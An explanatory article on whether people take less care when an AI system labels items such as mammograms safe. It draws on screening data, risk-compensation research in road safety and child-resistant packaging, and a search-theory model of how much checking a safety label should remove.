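# Do people take less care when an AI system labels something safe?

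## Safety labels, residual risk and what it means to take less care

Automated systems now sort mammograms, code changes and people into those that need attention and those that probably do not. A safety label is a system's output marking an item, task, place or person as low-risk. A person usually still decides how carefully to check what the system has labelled. Psychologists, engineers and doctors have studied for decades whether people check less carefully when they have this kind of help, how much less, and whether that does harm.

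Breast screening is a clear example. In Germany, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms independently. If either is suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the scan and decides whether to call the woman back for tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women through this programme at 12 sites. Radiologists there could choose to use an AI system called Vara MG, which scored each examination before anyone read it and tagged the least suspicious ones, 56.7% of the total, as "normal". Radiologists saw the tags as soon as they opened the worklist, and could switch to a tab of only the tagged scans to read them quickly one after another.

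The tags were mostly right. Doctors confirmed 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged examinations, about one in 5,800, though that figure leaves out any undetected cancers. Eisemann and colleagues think the tags let radiologists "allocate their time better". Each radiologist still decided how long to spend on a tagged scan.

### Tags, alarms and silence

The word "normal" in a worklist is an explicit label. A label can also be implicit, when a system that warns of problems gives no warning. Vara MG gave implicit labels too. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the program had scored it as highly suspicious, the program showed an alert suggesting where to look. Most scans triggered no alert, which could reasonably make a radiologist who knew about the feature somewhat more confident. Spell-checkers and collision warnings in cars give only implicit labels.

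Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished reliance on a warning system, which means relaxing when it is silent or shows green, from compliance, which means acting when it raises an alarm. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that each can go wrong. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong alarm or wrong advice. Omission errors matter most here because a mistaken safety label can cause them.

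### Ten thousand items

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 items, such as scans or code changes, 100 are faulty. An AI system labels 7,000 of the items safe, including 7 of the faulty ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safe | 7 | 6,993 | 7,000 |
| Not labelled safe | 93 | 2,907 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that contain a problem. Here it is 100 in 10,000, or 1%, which is realistic for breast screening. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* gives a prevalence of 0.71–1.22% in studies that counted cancers found between screening rounds as well as those found by screening.

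Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a person or a machine finds. The AI system kept 93 of the 100 faulty items out of the safe pile, so its sensitivity is 93%. Residual risk is the share of items labelled safe that contain a problem. The system labelled 7,000 items safe and 7 of them were faulty, so the residual risk is 0.1%. Both numbers describe the same seven mistakes, but a sensitivity of 93% makes the system sound as if someone should double-check it, while a residual risk of one in a thousand makes it sound as if it can be left alone.

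Residual risk is the number that matters most to the person holding a labelled item. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) makes this point in terms of negative predictive value, the probability that there is no problem when the system indicates none. This value equals one minus the residual risk, here 99.9%, and according to Meyer's analysis, reliance should depend on it. In the paper's experiment, students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue before each image. Between 75% and 95% of the green cues were correct, depending on the group, so the residual risk was 5–25%, at least fifty times the figure in the table.

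Residual risk also depends on where the system is used. Suppose the same software, with the same error rates on faulty and sound items, moves to a setting where 10% of items are faulty. It now labels about 6,430 items safe, and 70 of them are faulty. Its sensitivity is still 93% and the tag on the screen looks the same, but the residual risk has risen from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

### Protection and information

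Much of the theory about people relaxing comes from road safety, where the typical safety measure is a seat belt. According to Vrolix's (2006) review of that literature, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, seat belts reduce the chance of dying in a crash by 40–50% for people in the front seats. A driver who speeds up because the belt makes driving feel safer loses some of this benefit. Taking more risk, or less care, when one feels better protected is called risk compensation, and the part of the safety gain lost this way is called the offset. If belts alone would save 40 of every 100 people who would otherwise have died, and faster driving reduces that to 30, the offset is a quarter. The psychologist Gerald Wilde put forward a stronger claim, risk homeostasis, which holds that people keep adjusting their behaviour until they return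 to the level of risk they were willing to accept, so that the offset is close to complete in the long run.

A safety label gives people information but, unlike a seat belt, no direct protection. The 100 faulty items are still faulty after the software has run. Before, every item had a 1% chance of being faulty; now the 7,000 labelled safe have a 0.1% chance and the other 3,000 have a 3.1% chance. People benefit only if they use this information to check the labelled items less, the rest more, or both. Driving less carefully reduces the benefit of a seat belt, but an accurate label is meant to let people take less care with the items it marks safe. The question is whether they relax more than the residual risk warrants.

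Taking less care with labelled items could still offset some of the benefit of the labels. A reader who finds 80% of faults unaided might find 90% of those in the 3,000 unlabelled items by giving them extra attention, which is about nine more faults. If the same reader stops opening the 7,000 labelled items, they miss five or six faults that ordinary reading would have caught. That offsets about 60% of the gain, so the reader still finds more faults overall than without the labels. Had the software labelled 20 faulty items safe instead of 7, the same reader would have found fewer.

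Vrolix takes from the traffic psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg a distinction between objective safety, which is how safe a situation is, and subjective safety, which is how safe it feels. On this model, better visibility at a junction can raise the accident rate if it makes drivers feel safer by more than it makes them safer, and they speed up accordingly. In the example, a tenfold drop in worry about labelled items would be accurate. Ignoring those items altogether may even be right, because checking is not worthwhile below some error rate. Lijo (2026) works out this threshold in *Counting the Bandages*.

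Two terms describe relying too much on automation. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves, which can cause errors of omission and commission. The EU's AI Act also uses this term, and the European Commission's text of *Article 14* describes it as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

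Both definitions contain a comparison that people often forget. A missed cancer on a tagged scan does not by itself show that the radiologist was complacent, because with a residual risk of 0.1%, a reader who gives labelled items exactly the attention they deserve will still miss some of the seven. Alberdi and colleagues call it "normative reliance" when people search less because they have learned, correctly, that no prompt usually means no problem. They also warn against judging the operator with words like "complacency" before anyone has established what went wrong. In their study of computer prompts in mammography, the software led some readers into errors even though readers reported not trusting it. To show over-relaxation, a researcher has to know both how much people checked and how often the system was wrong, but many studies measure only one.

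### Three kinds of reduced care

"Taking less care" covers at least three things that can all end in the same missed fault.

One is accepting more risk. A radiologist sees a faint smudge on a scan and, working alone, would have called the woman back to be sure. With no prompt from the computer, the radiologist lets it go. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold. Up to a point it is sound reasoning. If smudges of this sort are ten times as common on faulty scans as on sound ones, then in the population above a smudge on an unsorted scan means about a 9% chance of cancer, and on a scan labelled safe about 1% (assuming the software had not already taken the smudge into account). Wiczorek and colleagues measured this kind of shift directly. From the rate at which a person correctly reports targets, H, and the rate of false reports, F, they computed a threshold

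c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher c means that the person wants stronger evidence before reporting a threat. Reliance is then c after a green cue minus c with no cue at all, and zero means that green cues made no difference.

Another way to take less care is to check less. Here the radiologist never sees the smudge because they stopped searching too early. Alberdi and colleagues call this "reduced search". It can happen without any trust in the machine. If a tool raises many false prompts, the reader spends time examining and dismissing each one, and searches everything else less thoroughly. Making readers commit to a provisional verdict before they see the computer's output is an obvious defence against reduced search, but it may do nothing about a raised threshold. Alberdi and colleagues also note that the longer procedure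 could add to the time pressure that cut the search short.

The remaining kind of reduced care is an organisation's decision to give items with a safety label fewer staff or less protection as a rule. In MASAI, a randomised trial that Eisemann and colleagues describe, software sorted mammograms into those for one reader and those for two. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which Google's system replaced the second reader and reading time fell by 32%. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that having no radiologist read the scans tagged "normal" would remove 56.7% of the reading. Under such rules, every remaining reader may be as careful as ever, but a fault gets through because the person who might have caught it was no longer assigned to look. Training staff to be vigilant will not change that. Whether the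 rule is a good one depends on the residual risk and on what the organisation does with the time it saves.

### Who bears the cost

A driver who takes a bend faster because of a seat belt mainly puts himself at risk, but the economist Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study began much of the argument, reported that car safety rules had moved some of the harm from drivers to pedestrians. When a radiologist hurries through the tagged scans, the physical risk falls entirely on the patient, who usually doesn't know there was a tag. Lijo makes the same point about mistakes in office work, whose consequences are borne "by someone, often someone else".

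Vrolix explains that economists use the term moral hazard when one party to a deal can pass costs on to the other and stands to gain by doing so. The concept comes from insurance and probably fits safety labels better than the comparison with a driver balancing speed against survival. Reckless drivers are held back by fear for their own safety, whereas radiologists have conscience, professional pride and the prospect of a complaint. These may be strong but work more slowly, since a missed cancer can take a year or more to come to light. Risk can also shift among the people the system is meant to help. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a medical aid could lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

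### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of roads and building sites cover large numbers of people who face a real risk of injury. But they mostly examine protective measures rather than safety information. Other changes also usually happen in the same years as a new law, so it is hard to isolate the effect of changes in people's behaviour.

In controlled experiments, researchers can set the residual risk, assign labels at random and count what people miss, but the conditions are often unrealistic. In Wiczorek and colleagues' study, half of all images contained a target, compared with about one in a hundred in screening, and students lost ten points for a mistake. Randomisation also identifies average effects, as Lijo stresses, and cannot establish whether a label changed the outcome for a particular item. Experiments with clinicians test people who do the job professionally, but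 their mistakes harm no patients, and they know they are being studied.

Deployed screening programmes have real patients and real cancer prevalence, but their radiologists also make their own choices. In the German study, some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to a different viewer for the others. The two groups therefore differed from the start, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. Missed cancers are also not counted until they are found in some other way.

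Case records from police and mental health services give the fullest account of how a low risk rating and a withdrawal of protection were related in one person's case. Because these records tend to begin with a death, investigators learn little from them about how many people with the same rating came to no harm.

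## The dispute over risk homeostasis

In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote in a footnote that, except in emergencies, better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. They thought a driver would soon learn how quickly the car could now stop and would leave less room in front. According to Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, the long argument over whether people cancel out part or all of a safety gain by taking less care began with that footnote. If people always cancelled out all of it, a more accurate safety label could never reduce harm.

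### Peltzman and the price of speed

The dispute became heated over safety features in American cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists those that the US government made compulsory in the mid to late 1960s: seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineers could estimate how many lives these would save if people drove as before, and in 1975 Peltzman studied whether drivers did.

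Peltzman's model assumes a perfectly rational driver who wants two conflicting things, safety and "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. Vrolix draws the trade-off as a straight line, on which each extra unit of intensity adds the same amount to the driver's risk of death. Safety devices reduce that amount, so the driver would be expected to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

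If the devices cut the risk per unit of driving intensity by 40%, a driver who changes nothing runs 40% less risk, while a driver who raises intensity by a third runs 80% of the old risk (0.6 × 1.33) and loses half the gain. Returning to the old risk would take two-thirds more intensity. The model allows any of these outcomes, so the size of the offset has to be estimated from data.

Peltzman used US accident figures from 1947 to 1972. In an interview, Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts, so that they could measure the benefit by comparing it with the actual rate. The assistant "couldn't find any benefit." Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that safety regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".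 He also found more property-damage accidents, alongside the shift of harm to pedestrians, so drivers themselves could have become safer while total deaths stayed the same. The abstract of his monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously calls the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Peltzman's conclusion depends on his estimate of what the death rate would have been without the rules. If the true figure was 30 deaths per 100,000 people and the model puts it at 25, then an actual rate of 25 looks like no benefit, even though the rules prevented a sixth of the deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* challenged this estimate. It reconstructed the time-series equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Their results also disagreed on important factors with those from Peltzman's cross-sectional data. The critique also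 objected that some variables were arbitrary or correlated with each other, and that important ones were missing.

The injury researcher Leon Robertson went further in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977). He adjusted Peltzman's model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed proxy variables that he thought distorted it. The results then supported the view that regulation had reduced deaths, and he saw no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars. *Behavioural and Analytical Considerations in Transport Safety policy* points out a gap in Peltzman's reasoning about pedestrians. If people adjust to danger, pedestrians should have become more careful as drivers became more reckless.

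*Give PrEP a chance*, a 2019 commentary on HIV prevention, describes Peltzman's results as "proven to be erroneous". That seems fair for his estimate of no benefit at all. It is less fair for his model, which would still hold if riskier behaviour offset only a tenth of the benefit.

### Wilde's thermostat

In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), Wilde concluded that the accident rate depends ultimately on "one factor only", the accepted level of risk, which he called the target. On this view, people eventually offset the full benefit of any safety measure that doesn't change the target.

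His account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes a loop. A driver arrives at a target level of risk by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of risky and safe behaviour, such as time saved, a fine or a dull journey. The driver compares this target with the risk they perceive on the road, and drives more or less carefully to close any gap. Together, all these decisions over a year produce a country's accidents. After a delay, the accident rate influences how dangerous the roads seem to the survivors, and the loop starts again.

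Wilde compares risk homeostasis to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room until the heating brings it back to the set temperature. Only turning the dial has a lasting effect. In the same way, wider lanes or better brakes should change the accident rate temporarily, while anything that makes people want to take less risk should change it for good. He also gives the example of a new cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers who care as much about their health as before would smoke twice as many.

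Jackson gives Wilde's formula:

A = R × H × N,

where A is a population's total accident loss, R the average target risk, H the average hours of exposure and N the number of people. Counting only deaths for simplicity, take 10 million people who each spend 300 hours a year on the road and accept one death per 3 million hours. They will have 1,000 deaths a year. New crash barriers might reduce this to 900 until drivers notice that the roads have become safer, and then it should return to 1,000. A bonus for accident-free driving that lowers R by 10% should bring it to 900 permanently.

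As an exception to his theory, Wilde accepts that actual risk can stay above or below the target if people consistently overestimate or underestimate it, just as a faulty thermometer keeps a house too hot or too cold. Safety labels influence these estimates, so if a label makes 7,000 items seem safer than they are, even Wilde's theory predicts lasting harm unless something corrects the impression.

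The geographer John Adams developed a looser version, which he calls the risk thermostat. His *Risk compensation processes and their implications* starts from four assumptions. Everyone has some propensity to take risks, which varies from person to person and depends partly on the rewards. People's perceptions of risk come from their own accidents and those of others. Each decision balances perceived risk against the propensity to take it. People who take more risks have more accidents on average. These assumptions explain why care rises and falls with perceived danger, but they do not yield a numerical prediction that can be tested.

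### A formula for what people give back

Leonard Evans, a physicist who studied traffic safety, thought that researchers should first record how much people respond and only then try to explain it. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), he proposed

actual change = (1 + f) × engineering change.

The engineering change is how much safety would improve if nobody changed their behaviour, and f is the feedback from people who do. The examples below are from Evans, but the values of f are illustrative because he thought most of the evidence was too uncertain for exact figures.

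| f | Deaths prevented if engineers expected 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 | A lower speed limit that may also have slowed traffic on other roads |
| 0 | 100 | Protective beams hidden inside car doors |
| −0.4 | 60 | Studded tyres, with which drivers took a bend faster but still had more grip to spare |
| −1 | 0 | Compulsory vehicle inspections |
| −1.5 | 50 extra deaths | Painted pedestrian crossings |

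When f is between 0 and −1, the offset is f without its minus sign, so an f of −0.4 means an offset of 40%. Wilde's theory requires f to be −1 in the long run for every measure that doesn't change target risk, while Peltzman's model allows almost any value below zero.

One experiment Evans describes comes close to giving a value for f. Drivers waited at a junction on a private road and judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could switch the waiting car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74 in terms of the margin. For compulsory seat belts, however, Evans put f between −0.1 and 0.2. He thought drivers required to wear belts were, if anything, more likely to become careful, perhaps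 because fastening a belt reminds them that they could crash.

Across 24 comparisons, Evans found examples in every range. Drivers tended to respond when they could feel a change in how the car handled, as with brakes, tyres and headlights. A trial of anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis fits that pattern. Drivers did not measurably respond to changes they could not see. They also responded little to devices that make a crash more survivable but no less likely, which Evans compares to the finding in criminology that the chance of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment.

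If this pattern carries over from driving to checking, people would respond to safety labels by taking less care, because a label is visible by design and concerns how likely a problem is rather than how bad it would be. This extrapolates from cars to computer screens, but it suggests that the reassuring results for seat belts don't apply to safety labels.

### Risks too small to notice

*Do Safety Measures Really Work* (McKenna, 1985) lists the conditions that Wilde's theory requires. People would need to have a simple idea of their accident risk, detect every change in it, and be able to compensate completely over time. It would also have to be impossible to discourage or prevent them from compensating.

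Risk homeostasis requires people to detect every change in risk, but some changes are too small to notice. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the road each year, and a new barrier design reduces it by a tenth. The barrier prevents one death in every 100,000 years of driving. No driver could learn this from experience, and few look up the national statistics. It is also hard to say how last year's accident rate would affect how fast someone takes a bend this morning.

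In the debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless, 2002), Robertson and Pless cite lotteries and casinos as evidence that the public understands probability poorly. They also argue that if drivers kept their risk constant, they would have stopped wearing seat belts once their cars had airbags, which has not happened. Observers in Newfoundland watched drivers before and after a seat-belt law and found no change in risky driving. Wilde can point to a study in which habitual non-users drove faster and closer to the car in front when made to wear belts, but these drivers may not be typical.

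Wilde's side of the debate relies on what happened when Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend as people discovered that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people take more care when they feel less safe, and relax when the feeling passes. It is weaker evidence for homeostasis, because the switch did not make the roads much safer or more dangerous in the long run. The return to the old trend therefore does not show what happens after a lasting change in danger.

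If people cannot perceive small risks, as the argument about tiny probabilities holds, they are unlikely to cancel out a safety gain precisely, but they are also unlikely to notice when a safety label has made them relax too much. Wilde's loop depends on people seeing mistakes, and there were so few confirmed cancers among the tagged scans in Germany that a radiologist who hurried through them could go a very long time without seeing a mistake.

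### Per kilometre, per hour or per head

Evans, Robertson and Pless all thought the long fall in road deaths disproved risk homeostasis. Robertson and Pless report that deaths of car occupants per distance travelled fell by nearly two-thirds in the United States between 1964 and 1990, and they attribute 90% of this fall to changes to vehicles. A later book by Evans, on the Science Serving Society site, reports a 94% fall in all US traffic deaths per distance travelled between 1921 and 2002.

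Adams (2011), in *Two methods of transport-safety myth building*, writes that the British death rate per vehicle-kilometre has fallen by about 5% a year since 1950, to a twentieth of its old level. He argues, against safety campaigners, that the contribution of seat-belt and drink-driving laws to this decline is statistically undetectable. This is a reasonable warning against crediting any one law with the decline. It doesn't support the claim that risk stays constant, because drivers did not cancel out the decline by taking less care, whatever caused it.

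Wilde replied that traffic policy should be judged by deaths per head of population, not per kilometre travelled. He compared his critics' measure to judging suicide prevention by deaths per kilometre of rope. Between 1927 and 1987, US traffic deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine, but he saw no clear trend in deaths per head. The ILO Encyclopaedia article makes the same distinction, but allows for periods of high unemployment.

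A falling death rate per kilometre can fit Wilde's theory if people travel faster. In his formula, deaths per kilometre equal deaths per hour divided by average speed. If people accept one death per 3 million hours and travel at 30 km/h, there will be one death per 90 million kilometres. At 60 km/h there will be one per 180 million, although each hour on the road is just as dangerous. But for speed alone to explain a ninefold fall, drivers who used to average 30 km/h would now have to average 270 km/h.

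Under the theory, the risk per hour of travel should stay constant. Road deaths per head equal that risk multiplied by the hours each person travels, so if they stayed level while people spent more time in cars, the risk per hour must have fallen. The level trend also ended, with US road deaths per head falling by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and continuing to fall afterwards.

Wilde has another defence, because A in his formula covers every kind of loss, including injuries, costs and dented cars. Jackson infers that fewer deaths alone would not show that people have come to accept less risk. That is correct in principle, but no country has an index of all accident losses, and nobody has measured target risk separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain. The theory seems confirmed when accidents return to their old rate after a safety measure, but if they stay down, a defender can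 say that the target must have fallen too, that drivers have yet to notice the change, or that the losses now occur where nobody counts them. Evans complained that supporters had revised the theory after each failed prediction until it could not be refuted. Even Adams, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*.

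Some researchers tried to avoid this problem by working in the laboratory. Hoyes and colleagues argue in *Risk homeostasis theory* that field studies of accident losses can never establish whether individuals have a target risk or whether it can be shifted, but that simulators might. Jackson had 24 people drive a simulator for four ten-minute sessions each, with either a high or a low speed limit and a penalty of either fifty cents or two dollars for causing an accident. They had more accidents when the penalty was lower, but the speed limit made no clear difference, as Wilde would predict. The effect of the penalty is convincing, though most theories would predict that people are more careful when the penalty is higher. The speed limit result is less convincing because small studies often fail to find differences that exist.

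Wilde's proposal that authorities reward people for avoiding accidents has held up better. The ILO article cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, in which incentives and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements. Another review found that incentives or feedback improved safety or reduced accidents in every study, at least in the short term. Wilde admits that some of this improvement may come from people hiding minor injuries to keep a bonus. *Risk homeostasis theory and its promise for improved safety* also showed that traffic deaths per head in seven countries rose and fell with the economy, which Wilde attributes to people accepting more risk when there is more to gain. But people also travel more in good times, so the figures cannot isolate the risk they accept per hour. Evidence that incentives work also doesn't show that better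 brakes and barriers fail, and an organisation can use both.

### Child-resistant caps

Drivers learn about road safety measures mostly by feel. Child-resistant medicine bottles are closer to a safety label, because their common name, "childproof", suggests to parents that they can stop worrying. The US Food and Drug Administration required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. In 1984 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that the caps had made no significant difference to aspirin poisonings among children, while the trend in poisonings from other painkillers had shifted upwards. He suggested that the caps had led parents to take less care with medicines in general, which he called the lulling effect.

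Viscusi's 1985 paper, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, extends the claim. Poisonings from products with safety caps showed no downward shift, which he attributes partly to parents leaving the caps off. Poisonings from related products without caps rose. The second finding is more worrying because a parent who is less careful with a capped bottle still has some protection from the cap, which is missing when they leave an ordinary bottle within reach. If safety labels had a similar spillover, people would also check unlabelled items less, even though those items now deserve more attention.

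Official figures look very different. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, emergency visits for swallowing products covered by the packaging law fell from 5.7 to 3.4 per 1,000 children under five between 1973 and 1978. For products outside the law, they rose from 1.8 to 1.9. If carelessness spreading to unregulated products caused this rise, it offset about 4% of the fall. Another CDC report gives a higher level for unregulated products but the same small rise. In the same report, poison centres recorded 65% fewer cases of young children swallowing aspirin or its substitutes after the law, and deaths from these drugs fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978.

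These figures do not quite rebut Viscusi's claim, which was about the trend. If poisonings were already falling before 1972, they could have kept falling without any caps. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, addressed part of this problem. It adjusted for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of each product people consumed, and estimated that the caps had saved about 700 children. Adjusting for consumption matters because poisonings from a painkiller can also rise when more households buy it. The commission was judging regulation in its own field, and it counted deaths where Viscusi counted poisonings, so both could be partly right. But if the caps saved hundreds of lives, lulling did not cancel out their benefit.

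It is also unclear whether lulling explains what Viscusi found. FEE, a free-market think tank, quotes him on another possibility, that people leave bottles open because the caps are hard to open. A parent who does this may be just as worried about poisoning as before. Labels cannot be hard to open, so his finding is relevant to them mainly if the effect came from the word "childproof" rather than from awkward caps. Poisoning totals cannot show which was the cause.

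### Full or partial offset

The evidence does not support risk homeostasis as a general law. In Evans's 24 comparisons, published in 1991, most values of f were clearly different from the −1 that it predicts. Vrolix's 2006 literature review found general agreement that road users adapt to certain measures. It also found that the amount of adaptation varies by measure. Changes in behavior often offset part of a measure's safety benefit and occasionally outweigh it.

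A 2023 study, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, looked at which drivers might be compensating, using a year of national police records from Israel and covering three car safety systems. Cars with the systems had more speeding tickets, but the link held only where there were also parking tickets, which the study treated as a sign of a general tendency to break rules. The study was observational, so the systems may not have caused the speeding. If they did, a modest average offset could come from a minority of drivers who become much less careful. An average over all the readers in a screening programme could likewise hide a minority who take much less care.

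## How much checking a safety label should remove

A researcher who says that people check too little needs to know how much checking would have been enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise machines, argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if they check less than an optimal observer would, one who divides their attention between several displays as well as possible. Like Alberdi and colleagues, they also objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator, according to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance.

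*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates an optimum of this kind for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, it showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. That improvement is hard to reconcile with complacency, since complacent people should get worse as they get used to the automation.

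In that model, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was. If the same were true of safety labels, they would be useless for deciding where to look. Other models lead to a different conclusion, because the best division depends on what the modeller penalizes.

### The search model

The model in Lijo's paper comes from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to find hostile submarines, as *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) recounts. The mathematician Bernard Koopman assumed that someone who searches steadily, with no clue where to look, is as likely to succeed in any one minute as in the next. Lijo applies this to a person checking an AI system's draft, but the mathematics is the same for an item with a safety label. If the item has a fault, the chance of finding it within V minutes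 is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. With κ at 5 minutes, a checker finds 63% of faults in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

Three more quantities complete the model. The probability that the item is faulty is q, which for a labelled item is the residual risk. A fault that the checker finds costs R minutes to repair. A fault that gets through costs c minutes later on. The expected cost of an item is then

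V + q [s(V) R + (1 − s(V)) c].

To find the best V, consider adding one short moment to a planned search. After V minutes, the probability that the item has a fault that the checker hasn't found is q exp(−V/κ). Searching further finds such a fault at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and each find saves c − R. More checking is therefore worthwhile as long as

q exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ > 1.

The checker should stop when the left side has fallen to 1, which happens at

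V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If the error rate q is below the threshold q†, even the first moment of checking is not worth the effort, and the best V is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so a missed fault takes ten hours to put right. That makes q† equal to 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for a calibrated checker, meaning one who knows the true error rate:

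| Share of items with a fault (q) | Best checking time per item | Share of faults found | Faults missed per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Under these assumptions, finding only 15% of faults is the right amount of care when 1% of items are faulty. But the right amount depends heavily on how much finding a fault is worth compared with the time spent checking. In the German screening programme, doctors confirmed cancer in about one in 5,800 of the scans tagged "normal". If a radiologist takes a minute on average to find a visible cancer, looking at tagged scans is worthwhile when finding a cancer now rather than later is worth more than 5,800 minutes, or about 97 hours, of the radiologist's time. Most people would value it far more than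 that, so on this model radiologists should at least look.

### Faster but no safer

The last column of the table hardly changes. The checker lets through 8.5 faults per 1,000 items whether the AI system's error rate is 30% or 1%. This is because the checker stops once the chance of an unfound fault has fallen to q†, which doesn't depend on how good the AI is. With a better AI system, the checker only reaches that point sooner. Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves 2.3κ minutes per item, here 11.5, as long as the error rate stays above q†.

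People offset the whole safety gain by being less careful, which resembles risk homeostasis, but the checker in this model has no target level of risk. They weigh minutes of checking against minutes of repair, and the expected total falls every time the AI improves. The effect also ends once the AI's error rate falls below q†. Nobody should check below that rate, and any further improvement means fewer missed faults.

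In the model, unlike in Wilde's theory, engineering can also reduce harm while people are still checking. Better tools for finding faults reduce κ. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, q† falls from 0.85% to 0.42%, so half as many faults get through. A label that shows where the AI looked, or which tests a code change passed, might therefore improve safety more than a more accurate label with no explanation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises some evidence that people respond in this way, from experiments in which they engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient.

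Lijo predicts that the rate of missed faults stays constant as an AI system improves, but nobody has tested this. The prediction also depends on the shape of the search curve. In 1961, de Guenin wrote in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that Koopman's exponential assumption was fairly realistic for many military searches but had definite drawbacks elsewhere. A proofreader, for example, might find the obvious errors in the first minute and then very little. When Lijo tried curves on which searching gets harder or easier as it goes on, the rate of missed faults changed with the AI's error rate.

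The result changes less if the checker can stop at the first fault they find. With the same costs, they miss 0.60% at an error rate of 30% and 0.84% at 2%, so slightly more faults get through when the AI system is better. The result is exactly constant only in the simplest version of the model. The general point seems more robust, that people who check sensibly will take much of an AI's improvement as saved time.

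### The cost of too much trust

Now suppose that the checker believes the AI is m times as reliable as it really is. They check for κ ln m fewer minutes and let through m times as many faults. Counting both the time saved and the later damage, the average loss per item is

κ (m − 1 − ln m).

With κ at 5 minutes and trust ten times too high, the net loss is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.3), or 33.5 minutes. The checker appears to save about 12 minutes, mostly by checking for less time and partly by finding fewer faults to repair. The extra missed faults add about 46 minutes of work later. A manager who measures only how long the original work takes would see an improvement.

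This formula holds when the true error rate is above m × q†, here 8.5%, because the over-trusting checker then still does some checking. Between 0.85% and 8.5%, the over-trusting checker doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller. Below 0.85%, too much trust causes no loss, because a calibrated checker wouldn't check either.

In the range where checking is worthwhile, trusting the AI too little wastes less time than trusting it too much. Someone who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about 7 minutes per item, compared with 33.5 for someone who thinks it is ten times more reliable. Lijo concludes that it is better to err in the "paranoid direction". *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a worker combines the AI's signal with their own judgement. In that model, some under-trust protects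 the worker's accuracy when the AI's help would otherwise reduce it.

However, this advice is wrong for very reliable labels. If 0.1% of labelled items are faulty and a checker believes that 1% are, they spend 0.8 minutes on each item and gain back about 0.1 minutes. Over 7,000 items, they waste about 86 hours that they could have spent on the other 3,000.

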